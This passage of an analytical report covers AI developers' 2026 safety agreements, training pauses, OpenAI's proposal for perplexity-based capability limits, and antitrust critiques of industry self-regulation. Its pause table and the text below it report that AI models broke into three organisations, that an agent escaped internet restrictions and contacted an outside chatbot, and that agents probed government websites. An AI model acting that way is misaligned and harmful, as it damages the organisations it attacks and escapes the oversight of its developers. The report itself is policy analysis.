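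On 9 November, France announced a second agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Signatories agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. Neither Google nor Meta had signed at the time of BetaKit's report. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

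### The pauses of 2026

Developers gave up more through pauses than through any of these agreements.

| When | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early August** | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | A forecast of Critical cyber capability, soon after the Hugging Face attack |
| **August** | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
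| **August** | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its own models' break-ins at three organisations |
| **September** | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
| **September** | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes its August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its own. The Press Trust of India traced OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got past internet controls on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

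Most of the pauses followed an incident at the company that paused, but OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model after tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor in those tests. The cancellation is better evidence for the value of foresight than the earlier restrictions on Astra, which did not keep that model off the market. However, it came about a week after the escape on 20 September, which gave OpenAI good reason to take poor test results seriously.

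Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, so the pauses were not joint action. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, which could mean that a careful developer would not have to stop alone.

### Pachocki's common limits

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI systems. For example, they might first have to find a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. His argument rests mainly on a forecast that AI will help improve its own basic training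 as early as 2027, which could make progress outrun supervision.

The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To get the logarithmic version that Pachocki uses, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

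log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A lower score means better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50 percent. He does not know what those abilities will be, and he has not proposed that range as the limit.

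Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the measure isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 180 for each model. If one company splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 260, their models score 0.90 and 0.69, and the second seems far more advanced.

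Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference. Other problems are harder to fix. Developers train on different data, so a test based on one company's code may favour that company's models. A developer could also keep to the limit but defeat its purpose by making a model more capable after its basic training, when the perplexity has already been measured. Pachocki accepts that perplexity would have to be one measure among several.

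A common limit would demand more than anything developers have agreed to so far, because it could stop a company from building a model it was able to build. Altman supports the idea. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or when it would start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. By late November, no other developer had agreed to a common limit.

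### Against the four tests

| | Demands | Inspection | Sanctions | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 commitments** | Modest | None, though researchers scored public disclosures | None | Average score of 53 percent, with nothing earlier to compare |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Sharing and research | None | No known use | None |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Access to the company | Potentially strong | None | Too early |
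| **SAFA** | Not yet public | By certified auditors, if it opens | Not set out | Not launched |
| **2026 accord** | New controls, at levels each company sets | By an auditor each company hires | None in law | Too early |
| **Paris call** | Testing, warnings and shutdowns | Some independent testing | None announced | Too early |
| **Common limits** | High | Not settled | Not settled | Not adopted |

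Inspection has improved most since 2023, at least on paper, while sanctions have barely changed. This gap is serious because outside auditing alone had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents under Responsible Care. A developer that breaks a commitment might still lose customers or staff, but no agreement ensures that it will.

### A cartel, or a substitute for law

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to large companies writing rules that protect their own interests. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which is consistent with that position because governments were involved.

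Hassabis's plan answers some of this. It would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, and most of the board would be independent. But somebody has to decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and a strict test costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. The SEC stopped the brokers' association from using a capital rule to shut some firms out, but nobody would have that power over SAFA as planned. Gomez's objection is therefore stronger against SAFA than against the body Hassabis first proposed.

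The lack of a supervisor also adds to the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions because the SEC supervised the rates. A private AI body could not rely on that reasoning. SAFA's announced tasks carry less antitrust risk, but developers would probably need an exemption or a government order before agreeing to a joint pause or Pachocki's limit.

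David Robinson, a former safety leader at OpenAI, objects that self-regulation of this kind cannot replace law. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules rather than voluntary standards. The developers can reply that they asked for federal oversight, did not get it, and are building what private standards they can. They can add that these would give legislators tested standards to adopt, as the grid council's did in 2005.

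This reply is partly fair, but the grid council's rules were voluntary for almost 40 years, and its existence helped persuade Congress that a law could wait. Wheeler similarly worries that an AI process run by the companies would let governments look busy without doing much. SAFA would be less likely to delay a law if its members kept asking for one after it opened.

### The pace since July

The nuclear utilities announced INPO three months after Three Mile Island and founded it about nine months after the accident. OpenAI confirmed joint work on a standards body two months after the Hugging Face attack. If SAFA opens by mid-April 2027, it will have taken no longer than INPO did.

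That comparison makes AI developers look faster than they were if their earlier work should count. They had been meeting in the Frontier Model Forum for three years before the attack, and Hassabis had been promoting his idea for months, whereas the utilities had to start almost from nothing. But the utilities had just seen a reactor melt down. AI developers have moved at a similar speed after an event that did most of them very little harm, which is some evidence that forecasts and government pressure can partly substitute for a disaster.

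In early December 2026, about four and a half months after the attack, SAFA has not opened. This is no sign of failure, because INPO had not opened at the same point after Three Mile Island, in mid-August 1979. But by then INPO's organizers had told the federal regulator how many staff they wanted, and they expected to make membership a condition of the insurance that every utility would need. The reported plans for SAFA include no comparable incentive for Meta to join.
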